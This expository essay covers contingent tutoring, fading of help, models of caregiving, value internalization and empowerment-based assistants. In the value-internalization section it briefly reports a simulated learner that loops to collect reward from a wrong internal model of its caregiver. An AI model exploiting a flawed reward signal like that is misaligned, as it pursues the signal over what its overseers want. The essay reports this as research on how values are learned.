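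Help is contingent when it increases after a failure and decreases after a success. As an algorithm, with L for the level of help:

1. Give help at level L.
2. If the learner fails, raise L by one and help again immediately.
3. If the learner succeeds, lower L by one for the next time help is needed.

The original rule specifies only "more" or "less" help. The one-level steps come from a tutoring program described in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999). In this invented example, a father starts at level 2.

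| Turn | Level | What the father does | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Tells her to get the four biggest blocks | Fails | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | Points to them | Succeeds | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Tells her to join two of them | Fails | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Points to a peg and the hole it fits | Fails | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | Turns the blocks so that the peg faces the hole | Succeeds | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | Points to the peg and hole on the other two | Succeeds | 2 |
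| 7 | 2 | Tells her to join the two pairs | Succeeds | 1 |

The father helps his daughter less because she keeps succeeding, and he would help more again if she began to fail. This gradual withdrawal of support as skill grows is called fading, and he never consciously decides to start it.

The rule requires the father to remember only the last level and whether it worked, whereas a tutor who uses Bayesian knowledge tracing keeps a probability of mastery and three numbers for updating it. Because it tracks so little, the rule responds to every failure with more help, even though a single failure is weak evidence. It also has a built-in success rate that nobody chose. The level goes down after each success and up after each failure, so it hovers where the two are about equally common. Unless the child does well even at level 1, about half of the father's instructions will fail.

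People find the rule hard to follow. Wood and his colleagues trained an experimenter to teach by it, and she followed it only about 85% of the time. Tutors more often repeat what they have just said and add detail, which can obscure the point. It may also be unclear whether the child has failed. If the father asks for the biggest blocks and his daughter starts joining two small ones correctly, he could treat that as a failure and point to the big ones. Wood would rather he helped her with the small ones, unless she has to learn one thing before the other.

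Some children can do this without training. In the same lecture, Wood describes a six-year-old girl and a boy who had to decide whether they had enough money for an eraser costing 18 pence. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one and concluded they didn't. The girl picked up the coin, said it was ten, counted slowly up from there, and then let him try. The next day, he could do a range of similar tasks alone. The researchers had picked children on the verge of understanding the idea, so the example illustrates good help but is weak evidence of how often help works this well.

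### Does contingent help work?

The first evidence came from research that Wood published with David Middleton in 1975, in which mothers taught their four-year-olds to build the pyramid. Their methods differed widely, and the more often a mother's help was contingent, the more of the pyramid her child could build alone afterwards. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) point to another result from that research. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child how to build the whole pyramid and then asking the child to do the same, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous."

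Demonstrating the full 21-block task gives a small child far more than she can remember, and it doesn't show the tutor which steps she can already do. Demonstrating a single step can still be the right way to teach it, and the contingent rule allows this at level 5.

The mothers' results show only a correlation, because nobody told the mothers how to teach. A child who learns quickly and shows clearly when she is stuck is also easier to help contingently, so her ability could account for both her mother's good teaching and her own good performance. To rule this out, a researcher has to assign the children to different kinds of help.

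In a 1989 experiment with difficult long-division problems, forty fourth- and fifth-graders were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of tutoring or to none. One kind gave a lot of support throughout, another gave a moderate amount throughout, and a third followed the contingent rule. In the fourth, called sequential, the tutor began every step with minimal help and increased it until the child succeeded. Children who had contingent tutoring did best immediately afterwards and were still ahead a week and a month later. The moderate group had an early advantage over the remaining groups, but it disappeared.

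The tests measured independent performance, and a month is long enough for the gains to count as learning. The contingent group also did better on new kinds of problems. But with forty children in five groups, each group had only about eight, so a few unusually able children could have changed the ranking, and the size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction.

Software can follow the rule exactly. Wood and Wood built it into a program called QUADRATIC, which taught 42 pupils aged 14 and 15 to expand expressions such as (x + n)². If a pupil succeeded after a level 3 hint, the next hint was at level 2. If the pupil asked for more help instead, it was at level 4. The results show what happens when learners control the timing of hints, but not whether contingent hints are better than other kinds, because every pupil who used the program got contingent ones.

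Wood and Wood left the timing of help to the pupils because the program couldn't tell whether a silent pupil was thinking or lost. Human tutors have the same problem to a lesser degree, and Wood doubts that anyone can say in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle. The takeover model produces an exact number of attempts, but only after someone supplies the child's likely skill and the value of each outcome.

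John Anderson, who had built tutoring software, warned Wood that pupils would keep asking for hints until the program gave them the answer. Wood expected instead that the weakest pupils would refuse help they needed. Wood's results with the algebra tutor mostly supported his view. Pupils who knew less asked for help more often overall, because they made more errors, but they were less likely to ask after any given error. Some made as many as 30 unsuccessful attempts in a row. A contingent helper who waits for a request will therefore tend to be too slow with the learners who most need help.

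### The assistance dilemma

A helper could follow the contingent rule on whether to increase or reduce help and still give too much or too little overall. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven described this assistance dilemma in a 2007 review of experiments with tutoring software and regarded it as a fundamental open problem.

Part of the case for withholding help comes from research on spaced practice, which Robert Bjork calls a "desirable difficulty" because it lowers scores at first but helps people remember. If a hint removes the difficulty, it may remove the benefit too. Manu Kapur's idea of productive failure goes further by having students attempt a problem they can't yet solve before the teacher explains the solution. The failed attempt is supposed to show them what the explanation has to account for. The teacher still gives a lot of help but delays it.

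The case for giving help is strongest with beginners. A worked example, which is a problem with its full solution written out, saves a beginner from spending most of the lesson on steps that lead nowhere. In three studies of tutoring software, students who received worked examples learned more efficiently than students who had only tutored problems. For someone who already knows the method, though, reading every step may waste effort. Help that benefits beginners can hold back more advanced learners, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. The effect doesn't always appear. Somewhat to the researchers' surprise, one comparison of examples and problems found no sign that learners with high and low prior knowledge benefited differently.

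Results from the algebra program fit the idea that struggling affects beginners differently. Wood and Wood divided the pupils by their scores on an earlier test and controlled for remaining differences in prior knowledge. Among the 20 pupils who started with less knowledge, those who made more errors learned less (a correlation of −0.51). Among the 22 who started with more, the correlation was close to zero (0.04). The difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Errors may also be a symptom of confusion rather than a cause of it.

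Across all the pupils, those who worked more slowly learned more, once the researchers had allowed for prior knowledge. Withholding help gives a learner time to think, which seems to be the valuable part, but it also lets her make one wrong guess after another. Wood similarly distinguishes errors a child makes while exploring, which can be useful, from errors she repeats after being told they are wrong.

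LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a page from a research center on learning, quotes Koedinger and Aleven's proposal that researchers stop asking which side is right, measure how assistance varies, and then estimate the best amount for a given goal and state of knowledge. As an invented example, suppose a girl learns 10 units when she succeeds with level 1 help, because she did nearly all the thinking, and 8, 6, 3 and 1 units when she succeeds at the next four levels. More help also makes success more likely. Her expected learning at each level is the chance that she succeeds multiplied by the amount she learns when she does.

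| Level of help | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 1 × 3 = 3.0 |
| 5 | 1 × 1 = 1.0 | 1 × 1 = 1.0 | 1 × 1 = 1.0 |

The best level of help is 4 for the beginner, 3 for the intermediate learner and 1 for the advanced learner. Help should fade as a learner improves. If she keeps getting level 4 help, which was best for her as a beginner, she will later learn less than half of what she could. For all three learners, a helper who followed the contingent rule for many turns would spend more turns at the best level than at any other.

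That agreement depends on the numbers. If the girl learned 5 units instead of 1 from watching a demonstration, demonstrations would be best for both the beginner and the intermediate learner. The contingent rule would still move away from demonstrations every time they worked, because it responds to success and doesn't account for how much she learns from each one.

The table also assumes that a failed attempt teaches nothing. If each failure were worth 2 units, perhaps because a good explanation follows, the beginner's best level would drop from 4 to 3. If each failure did 3 units of harm, through confusion or discouragement, her best level would rise to 5. Much of the disagreement about withholding help is about the value of a failed attempt, which probably differs between a child who is exploring and one who is making her thirtieth wrong guess.

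### Planning the next step

A helper who wants to maximize learning can treat teaching as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), as *Ask or Tell* does, with the learner's knowledge as the hidden state. To plan, the helper also needs a model of how likely each action is to change what the learner knows.

Suppose a tutor thinks there is a 40% chance that a girl has mastered fractions. Withdrawing help is worth 10 if she has and 0 if she hasn't. The tutor can first explain the method once more, which subtracts 3 for the time it takes and gives her a 50% chance of learning the skill if she lacks it. The tutor can also test her first with one unaided problem, which subtracts 0.5 and teaches her nothing. As in the earlier knowledge tracing example, a girl with the skill gets the problem wrong 10% of the time, and a girl without it guesses right 20% of the time.

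| Chance that she has mastered it | Withdraw help now | Explain first | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 | Explain |
| 0.40 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 | Test |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 7.2 | Withdraw |

When the estimate is 40%, the tutor should test her. If she answers correctly, the estimate rises to 75% and the tutor should withdraw the help. If she answers incorrectly, it falls to about 8% and the tutor should explain.

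The best plan also depends on the learner model. If an explanation worked nine times in ten, the tutor should skip the test and explain immediately. If it worked only one time in five, the tutor should withdraw help immediately, since another explanation would rarely be worth the time. That recommendation sounds harsh, but it follows from allowing only one explanation of one kind, whereas a real tutor would look for a better explanation.

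The contingent rule is cruder than this plan, but less vulnerable to wrong assumptions about the learner. A tutor with the wrong learner model could keep confidently making the wrong choice, while a father who follows the contingent rule will change his level of help as soon as it fails. The plan works better when testing takes little effort and explaining takes a lot, because the contingent rule never tests a learner just to find out what she knows.

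### Withdrawing the help

Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, argues that support should count as scaffolding only if it fades. He calls support that never fades distributed intelligence, meaning that the person and the tool accomplish the task together. For example, an office worker might always get her formulas from an assistant. This may serve her well, since many activities are impossible without a computer and nobody expects people to do them unaided, but it shouldn't be described as teaching her to write formulas.

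Pea's distinction suggests a test, which is to remove the support and see what the learner still does without it. He applies it to software that makes students label each statement about an animal's behavior as an observation or an interpretation. Their work will be properly labeled because the software requires it, so Pea asks whether they still separate observations from interpretations once the software is gone. If they don't, they may only have been supplying the labels it required.

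The evidence that contingent help works is stronger than the evidence on how fast to withdraw it. In the pyramid studies, contingent tutors added help after failures and removed it after successes, so the results can't show how much of the benefit came from removing help, or whether removing two levels at a time would have been better. In the long-division experiment, the sequential tutor went back to minimal help at the start of every step, however much the child had needed on the last one. The children in that group did worse and disliked the sessions more. That counts against withdrawing everything at once, but many gradual schedules remain untested.

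A better experiment would pair learners. The first child in each pair would get contingent help, and the second would get the same help at the same moments, regardless of how she was doing. The total amount of help and the rate of fading would then be the same for both. If the first child did better alone a month later, the reason would have to be that the help had followed her own successes and failures. To find the best rate of fading, a researcher would then vary how many successes a child needs before help is reduced.

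Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, describe fading as difficult for both human teachers and AI tutors, because it is hard to judge when a learner can do without support. They propose that an AI tutor should withdraw its prompts based on a student's speed and accuracy on past tasks. These measures can mislead if the student had help with those tasks. For example, a student who writes essays quickly and accurately from a template may still be unable to write one without it.

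The contingent rule partly avoids this mistake, because the helper responds to a success with help only by trying slightly less help. If the boy can't manage without the template, his next attempt will show it, and the helper can give the template back. If a timetable permanently removes the template in the third week and that is too early, he will be stuck. Until someone has compared schedules properly, it is safer to withdraw help in small, reversible steps, especially with beginners, who seem to lose the most from repeated failure.

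## How does caregiving differ from helping and teaching?

A father can use the contingent rule to decide how much to help his daughter build a pyramid, but not whether she should learn to build one. As her caregiver, he also has to decide what is worth learning, when she would be better off if he did the job for her, and when to stop her from doing something she badly wants to do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that such decisions are part of a distinctive kind of relationship, and that people have an everyday theory of that relationship, much as they do of how objects fall.

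### Three aims of care

Gopnik describes care as asymmetrical and altruistic. *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?* (Thomas, Steele et al., 2025), which Gopnik co-wrote, compares care with other relationships. Friends trade favors and expect them to be returned. Members of a close group pool what they have and pursue shared goals. Domination is as unequal as care, but the weaker person serves the stronger one's goals, whereas in care the inequality leads the stronger person to serve the weaker one.

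A caregiver can still be unsure what to aim for. Gopnik and colleagues distinguish three possible aims: what is objectively good for the person, what the person thinks is good, and the person's capacity to pursue their own goals. They mention an elderly parent who insists on eating badly or on staying in a house that is no longer safe. A son or daughter caring for this parent would act differently under each aim.

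| Her aim | The stairs | The meals |
|---|---|---|
| What is good for him | Moves him to a ground-floor apartment | Has balanced meals delivered |
| What he wants | Leaves the house as it is | Buys the sausages |
| His capacity to pursue his own goals | Adds a handrail and finds a physiotherapist to practice the stairs with him | Teaches him to cook a few other dishes |

Building his capacity is more than a compromise between the other two, since it may take more of her time than either and for some months leaves him at greater risk than the apartment would. He might also refuse the physiotherapist. Thomas and colleagues say that a caregiver who helps an elderly parent do what he wants, against her own judgment, is putting his autonomy first. But "autonomy" can mean being free to make a decision or being able to carry it out. If he refuses to practice, his daughter can respect his freedom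 only by giving up on his ability. Gopnik describes the aims but doesn't rank them.

### Why other theories fit care badly

Economists and many philosophers explain cooperation as a social contract, in which independent people each do better by taking account of one another's interests. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, argues that care has a different structure. An infant can't bargain and won't repay its caregiver. Markets also depend on goods being interchangeable, whereas a mother cares for her own baby in particular and would not exchange it for an equally healthy one.

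Gopnik and colleagues point out that even when caregivers are paid, the money usually comes from someone other than the person receiving care, and that paid caregivers often feel altruistic toward the people they look after. Gopnik knows a home nurse who shopped for her patients' food and set rat traps in their rooms, although health insurance didn't cover either.

Moral theories that treat everyone alike also have trouble explaining caregiving. For a utilitarian, the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. Suppose two parents give up their jobs to spend a dying child's last year with her. They may lose more than she gains, yet most people admire them. A Kantian looks for duties that bind everyone, such as the duty not to lie. But parents feel bound to their own child in a way they don't to a stranger's child with the same illness.

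Gopnik considers whether special obligations to a dying child somehow raise total well-being, or whether "look after those close to you" is itself a universal duty. She rejects both ideas as too much of a stretch. The second deserves more consideration than she gives it. A rule that parents should put their own children first applies equally to everyone, and children probably do better with a few devoted adults than with a whole town that is mildly concerned about them. But the rule still leaves out the reason the parents would give, which is about this child in particular. Gopnik also recognizes that devotion to one's own family can turn into indifference or hostility toward other people.

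For a modeler, the dispute affects whose utility goes into the equation. In the model by Ullman and colleagues, the number ρ measures how much a helper cares about another person's reward. A mother's ρ would be large for her own child and much smaller for a stranger's, and it wouldn't shrink if the child never did anything for her in return. Gopnik objects to describing care as adding another person's goals to one's own, because a caregiver sees that the two sets of goals conflict and helps anyway. The equation can represent that conflict as the cost of the helper's action. The three aims are harder to represent, because the only good the equation includes is the reward the other person is pursuing now.

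### How children judge caregivers who get in the way

Under that equation, a mother who carries her baby away from a basket of scissors looks like she is hindering him. *Early Evaluations of Caregivers Who Help and Hinder Safe and Dangerous Goals*, by Tompkins and Lindsey Powell, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, examines whether children see her that way. Children heard stories about babies who wanted to play with a basket of toys or a basket of sharp tools. In each story, the mother either brought the baby to the basket or carried him away. The children rated the mother's action from 0 (very bad) to 5 (very good), so 2.5 is neutral. The first experiment took place in a science museum with 32 four-year-olds, and the second online with 24 four-year-olds and 24 five-year-olds.

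| What the mother does | Age 4, museum | Age 4, online | Age 5, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings the baby to the toys | 4.59 | 4.42 | 4.54 |
| Carries him away from the toys | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Brings him to the sharp tools | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Carries him away from the sharp tools | 3.09 | 3.46 | 4.42 |

Even the youngest group condemned the mother who brought the baby to the tools, so the children cared about more than whether he got what he wanted. They were slower to approve of the mother who protected him. The museum group's average of 3.09 was not reliably above neutral, and in the online group, ratings of the protective mother rose with age. The babies whose mothers carried them off were visibly upset, and the youngest children may have been reacting to that distress without giving the mother credit for her intention.

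The results were less clear when the danger was less obvious. Tompkins and Powell also asked the children whether balloons are safe for babies, then told them about one mother who let her baby play with balloons and another who didn't. Children who thought balloons were unsafe had no consistent opinion of either mother. Tompkins and Powell suggest that seeing what a mother did might have made these children doubt their own judgment.

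Older children treat a parent's intervention as evidence that an object is bad. In *5- to 8-year-olds Expect Parents to Protect Children from Harm*, Carrillo, Jara-Ettinger and Leonard showed 35 children a story in which someone quickly takes an unfamiliar object away from a child. When the child's parent took it, 71% guessed that the object was bad. Children were less likely to guess this when a friend took it.

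A helper can also refuse a request to serve the goal behind it. In *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, Yang and Liberman told children aged 3 to 12 about a character who asks another for a cup without knowing it has a hole. When the first character wanted to drink water, 48 of 71 children expected the second to hand over an unbroken cup instead. When the first character only wanted to keep a ball from rolling away, which either cup could do, 31 of 74 expected this. In a second study, 77 of 129 children expected a classmate to hand over the unbroken cup, but only 45 of 120 expected it of an enemy.

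The helper with the cups knows better how to reach the other person's goal, but accepts the goal. Children find it harder to override the goal itself. Tompkins and Powell describe an earlier experiment by Martin, Lin and Olson, in which five-year-olds could give another child the chocolate he asked for, although it would make him sick. They refused if they could offer fruit snacks instead, but gave him the chocolate if the only alternative was carrots.

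All these experiments concern people who prevent harm or disappointment. Powell also argues that caregivers must sometimes withhold help so that a child becomes more independent, as the father does when he leaves the latch alone. Her abstract for the symposium organized by Gopnik and colleagues describes this idea but reports no findings on it. Withholding help may be harder for a child to recognize as care, because no visible danger explains it. Giving help can also have hidden drawbacks, including feelings of incompetence (Sierksma and Shutts, 2025, *The Unintended Negative Consequences of Help in Childhood*).

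### A model with two periods

Kleiman-Weiner builds his model of care around the learner's capacity to act alone. He divides the learner's life into a developmental period, when the caregiver is present, and an autonomous period, when the learner has to manage alone. The developmental period is unusually long in humans. Gopnik notes that chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by age seven, while people in foraging societies aren't self-sufficient until they are at least fifteen.

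A helper tries to maximize the learner's utility during the first period, and a caregiver tries to maximize it during the second. Kleiman-Weiner's abstracts put this in words. In the notation of a Markov decision process, with the caregiver leaving at time T, the two objectives are

Helper: choose π to maximize E[ Σ over t ≤ T of R(s_t, a_t) ]

Caregiver: choose π to maximize E[ Σ over t > T of R(s_t, a_t) ]

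Here π is the policy that the helper or caregiver follows until time T, R is the learner's reward, and E is the expected value. After T, the learner chooses every action herself, so the caregiver can affect the second sum only through what the learner has at T, such as her skills, beliefs and circumstances. A father who opens every box does well on the first objective but badly on the second.

Kleiman-Weiner distinguishes care from both helping and teaching by its focus on exploration and growing autonomy. The teacher in Shafto and colleagues' model already knows which concept to convey, whereas a caregiver is preparing a child for tasks that neither can list. With the pipe toy, a teacher who cares only about the squeak should demonstrate it, while a caregiver who can't foresee which function the child will need has a reason to let the child explore first.

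The caregiver's objective is easy to write down, but Kleiman-Weiner says in the symposium organized by Gopnik and colleagues that it is generally intractable. A caregiver who chooses among five levels of help at each of 20 moments has about 95 trillion sequences to compare. To score one sequence, the caregiver would have to predict how the learner will change in response, what situations she will face later and what she will do in each. Predicting what she will do means solving her planning problem, and the solution depends on what she has learned by then. Parents can't rely on trial and error either, because they find out how the second period went only after the first is over.

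Kleiman-Weiner therefore expects caregivers to pursue nearer goals that tend to lead to independence, such as shaping the child's surroundings and reducing risks. He suggests that machine learning may offer approximate solutions. One is curriculum design, which orders tasks so they are easier to learn. A child might try simple latches before combination locks, for example. Another is safe exploration, in which the learner tries things freely but can't make a disastrous mistake. Similarly, a parent might put away the scissors but let the child play with the latch. He also suggests maximizing empowerment, which would keep many outcomes within the learner's reach, so the caregiver wouldn't need to predict which ones the learner will want.

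People associate caregivers with exploration. Annya Dahmani, Gopnik and others presented 87 children and 79 adults with stories about children who could try something new or stick with something familiar. Both groups expected more exploration when a parent was present. The studies measured what people predict, though, and real children may behave differently.

### When is it worth letting her try?

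Read literally, the caregiver's objective gives the first period no weight. Neither the girl's pleasure in the toy today nor her tears over the latch would count. A modeler can bring the present back by adding the two periods together:

total = w × utility now + number of later tasks × chance of success alone

where w is the weight on the present and each later success is worth 1. Suppose that if the father does a task for his daughter, it is worth 1 now and leaves her with a 0.3 chance of managing each similar task alone. If he lets her try, it is worth only 0.5 now, but her later chance rises to 0.6. With w = 1, the totals are as follows.

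| Later tasks she will face alone | He does it | He lets her try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

If he lets her try, he gives up 0.5 now but gains 0.3 on each later task. Waiting is therefore better if the expected number of later tasks is more than 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7. A one-in-five chance of ten later tasks is just enough, since the expected number is two.

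The threshold depends heavily on what he assumes.

| Assumption | Later tasks needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| As above | More than 1.7 |
| The present counts three times as much | More than 5 |
| Someone else will do half of the later tasks for her | More than 3.3 |
| She would practice alone anyway, which halves the gap in skill after each task | At least 3 |
| The present counts for nothing | Any at all |

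If a helper will do every later task for someone, that person's own skill adds nothing, so no number of later tasks justifies waiting while they learn. An office worker who expects to have an AI assistant for the rest of her career might reasonably conclude that she doesn't need to learn to write spreadsheet formulas. She would be wrong if the assistant sometimes fails, or if writing formulas teaches her something she needs to know to check them.

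The two-period model also helps explain the extra reward for a child's own success, which the takeover model assumes. Part of that reward could come from preparing the child for later tasks. If so, a parent should be more patient when a child is tying shoelaces than when the child is putting on hockey gear they will never wear again.

Participants in the experiment by Sundar and colleagues favored the learner's knowledge only when it had future value. This result is informative because people who simply enjoy teaching, or who think effort is always good for a learner, would have favored knowledge even when it had no later use.

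The direction of people's preference fits the worked example, in which the father does the job himself if no later tasks are coming. But the abstract by Sundar and colleagues doesn't report the sample size or how much future value it took to change people's choices. An experiment that varied the number of later tasks could show whether people switch to teaching near the point the model recommends or follow a rougher rule, such as "teach if it will ever be useful." Kleiman-Weiner's broader framework has likewise appeared only in abstracts. His research statement in the Jacobs Foundation's *Max Kleiman-Weiner* describes computational models of caregiving as something he aims to develop.

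### Passing on values

So far the learner's reward R has been fixed, and the caregiver has only made her better at getting it. Real caregivers also change what children want, often by praising or scolding them. How praise can do this is a puzzle, because a learner who behaves well only for praise should stop when the caregiver leaves and the praise ends.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, reproduced the puzzle in a simulation. Their learner, a computer program, moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver gave the program a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square, which had no other value. The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds, and the program soon stopped reaching the square because moving forward now brought only the penalty.

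The researchers then gave the learner an internal model of the caregiver's rewards. Its utility became

U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the reward from the caregiver, and R_i is the learner's internal reward, its prediction of what the caregiver would have given. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. After the caregiver left, this learner kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. After training with one obstacle, it also improved on grids with five, using only its internal rewards. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second character reached the square, which required the learner to move a boulder out of the way. The learner with internal rewards kept helping after the caregiver left.

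When the researchers trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal rewards rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the square less often. The model was wrong about what the caregiver liked, so the learner could collect reward by going around in loops. *Value Internalization* also points out that praise can mislead a learner about what matters. If the caregiver had praised the learner for moving the boulder, it would have learned to value moving boulders, whether or not this helped anyone.

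The later paper *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) takes up the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea that machines should relate to people as a mother relates to her child. In its design, what a machine learns from its upbringing determines which actions are permitted, and its own rewards only rank those actions. If the water is poisoned, for example, the only permitted action is to swap it.

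Rong and Kleiman-Weiner use their model to suggest when a learner is ready for independence. Let n be the amount of feedback she has received, B(n) the benefit of having internalized it, and C(n) the cost to her and her caregiver. She is ready when

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

which means that a little more feedback would cost more than it is worth. Suppose another year at home would improve a young woman's later life by 5, the year after by 2 and the year after that by 1, and that each year costs 1.5. She should stay for two more years and then leave.

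The rule assumes that the caregiver's values are worth copying. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner reason that values evolved over many generations tend to benefit a learner who acquires them accurately. But a daughter who perfectly internalized her mother's rewards would still pursue only what her mother would have praised, even when acting alone. Thomas and colleagues describe care for adolescents and students as helping them form new goals of their own. A learner that only predicts its caregiver's approval can't form such goals. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner leave open what kind of internal model could reward curiosity.

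In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) argues that caregiving should develop the capacity to care. He says this capacity includes being open to finding something important, putting the concern into words, committing to it without guarantees, and coordinating with other people to look after it. He denies that values exist before people care about things.

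If he is right, the two-period objective has a serious gap. A caregiver who can shape what the learner wants can raise her later utility by making her want things that are easy to get. Suppose a girl who loves climbing would get a utility of 10 from reaching a summit and would reach it four times in ten, for an average of 4 per attempt. If her parents taught her to prefer television, she would get 5 every time, so the objective favors television. To avoid this, the model needs a standard for what is worth wanting that doesn't come from the learner's later satisfaction. The capacity to care isn't enough, since Rousse acknowledges that drug cartels care about their operations too. He adds ethical limits, such as accountability and respect for autonomy, but doesn't express them mathematically.

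### When there is no independence to prepare for

Some of the people who need the most care will never live independently again. Gopnik counts a husband caring for a wife with Alzheimer's disease among the most vivid examples of love and commitment. Under the two-period objective, everything he does for her may score zero, because none of it affects a later period in which she acts independently. Brushing her hair or easing her pain would then score the same as leaving her by herself.

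Kleiman-Weiner partly answers this by saying that elderly care aims to preserve capacity. Suppose the widower can dress himself on 70% of mornings. His chance of managing alone falls to 30% if his daughter always dresses him, but only to 60% if he struggles through it himself. With the same values for the present as in the girl's case, the daughter should let him struggle if he will have to dress himself at least twice more. The calculation is the same whether practice builds a skill or slows its loss.

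This answer doesn't cover people in the last weeks of life or people with dementia whom practice no longer helps. Nothing the caregiver does can change the second sum, so the choice must depend on how the person feels now. Giving the present some weight solves this, but caring for a dying man then counts as ordinary help in the model. Gopnik's account still distinguishes care from help, because care can be asymmetrical and altruistic whether or not the person has a future. The two-period model is therefore more convincing as a theory of one of her three aims than of care in general.

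The present matters for children too. If only a daughter's adult life counted, her father should accept ten miserable years of piano practice to improve it slightly. Gopnik suggests that caring for children may be good in itself, whatever its later effects. She also observes that the effects of early care programs on test scores often fade after a few years, while their effects on health and incarceration last longer, and she suggests that the care may matter more than the lessons. If so, an afternoon of comfort or play may prepare a child for independence better than it appears to, and parents will face fewer conflicts between a child's happiness now and her abilities later. When they do face one, parents can use evidence about later success to estimate how much she would gain by struggling, but they still have to decide how much her unhappiness today should count.

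## Can an assistant support people without knowing their goals?

A father who can't foresee what his daughter will want in ten years can still try to keep many options open to her. Kleiman-Weiner suggested this approach for caregivers, and computer scientists have built assistants on the same idea. These assistants try to increase how much a user's actions can change what happens next, which researchers call the user's empowerment. In an assistance game, by contrast, the assistant tries to work out what the user wants.

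### Measuring influence in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the person's current state, A is the sequence of her next n actions, S′ is the state she ends up in, and p(a) is a rule for choosing among the possible sequences. I is mutual information, the number of bits that her actions reveal about where she ends up. It can be written as

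I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when she can end up in many different states, and the second is small when each action has a predictable result. Because the formula takes the maximum over all ways of choosing, it measures what she could bring about, whatever she actually does.

In a deterministic world the second term is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach. A person who can reach two rooms has 1 bit of empowerment. If someone opens a door that lets her reach four, she has 2 bits. A second door into a room she could already reach adds nothing. Empowerment is lower when the results of her actions are unreliable. A lamp switch gives her 1 bit if it always works, about 0.53 bits if it does the opposite one time in ten, and 0 bits if the lamp comes on at random.

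The empowerment formula ignores how valuable each state is, so access to an empty closet adds as much as access to a library. Many assistants also use a variant called effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual behavior instead of the maximum over all possible behavior. If someone has four open doors and takes one of them 97 times in 100 and each of the others once, their effective empowerment is only about 0.24 bits.

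### Why children might seek control

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), which Gopnik co-wrote, uses empowerment to connect two theories of learning. In Bayesian theories of causal learning, a child weighs hypotheses about what causes what, but there are far too many to search. In reinforcement learning, a learner repeats whatever brought a reward, which gives her little reason to experiment. Rewarding new information doesn't fully solve this, because television static is always new and a learner who sought novelty could watch it forever.

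A learner who sought empowerment would ignore the static because she couldn't affect it. She would look for actions with varied and predictable effects. Yiu and colleagues adopt the view that X causes Y if intervening to change X would change Y. On this view, her search for control would also lead her to causes, and knowing them would give her more control. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet combined the two theories in a single formal model.

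Some of their evidence comes from 1970s studies of infants. Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to babies' feet, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to move the mobile. In related experiments, infants kept producing an effect even when they barely looked at it, and they smiled when the effect depended on their actions but not when it happened regardless of what they did.

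Yiu and colleagues tested the idea with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults, who watched three machines turn one star into another. The first always made the same size of star, whichever slot the star went into. The second made small, medium or large stars depending on the slot, and the third made a random size. Only the second let its user control the size, and that control amounts to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

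The researchers then added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star. Among the children, 46% chose the right slot on the second machine, compared with 81% of the adults and a chance level of 33%. Asked which machine they would keep for making new things at work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the second. When the question was about play, 59% of the adults still chose it, but the children spread their choices almost evenly over the three machines.

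A second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used machines that each had one controllable feature and another that changed randomly. When the goal was to make things bigger, 73% of the children chose the machine that controlled size, so most could ignore the random changes in brightness.

These results show that children recognize control and use it. They are weaker evidence that children value control for its own sake, because most of the questions gave them a goal that only a controllable machine could reliably achieve. The question about play gave them no such goal, and there the children showed no preference. The infants who kept kicking are better evidence that children value control itself.

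Yiu and colleagues also distinguish two ways to gain empowerment. A person can learn how the world works, or she can change the world so that it responds better to her, as an engineer does by fitting a car with a gas pedal. They think learning is much more effective, but the assistants researchers have built so far mostly work by changing the world.

### Assistants that clear a path

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, imagine a person whose hallway is full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the far end, or it could move the objects and let her walk wherever she likes. To encourage the second kind of help, they add the person's empowerment to the robot's ordinary reward:

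R = R_original + c × E(person)

The number c sets how much her empowerment counts.

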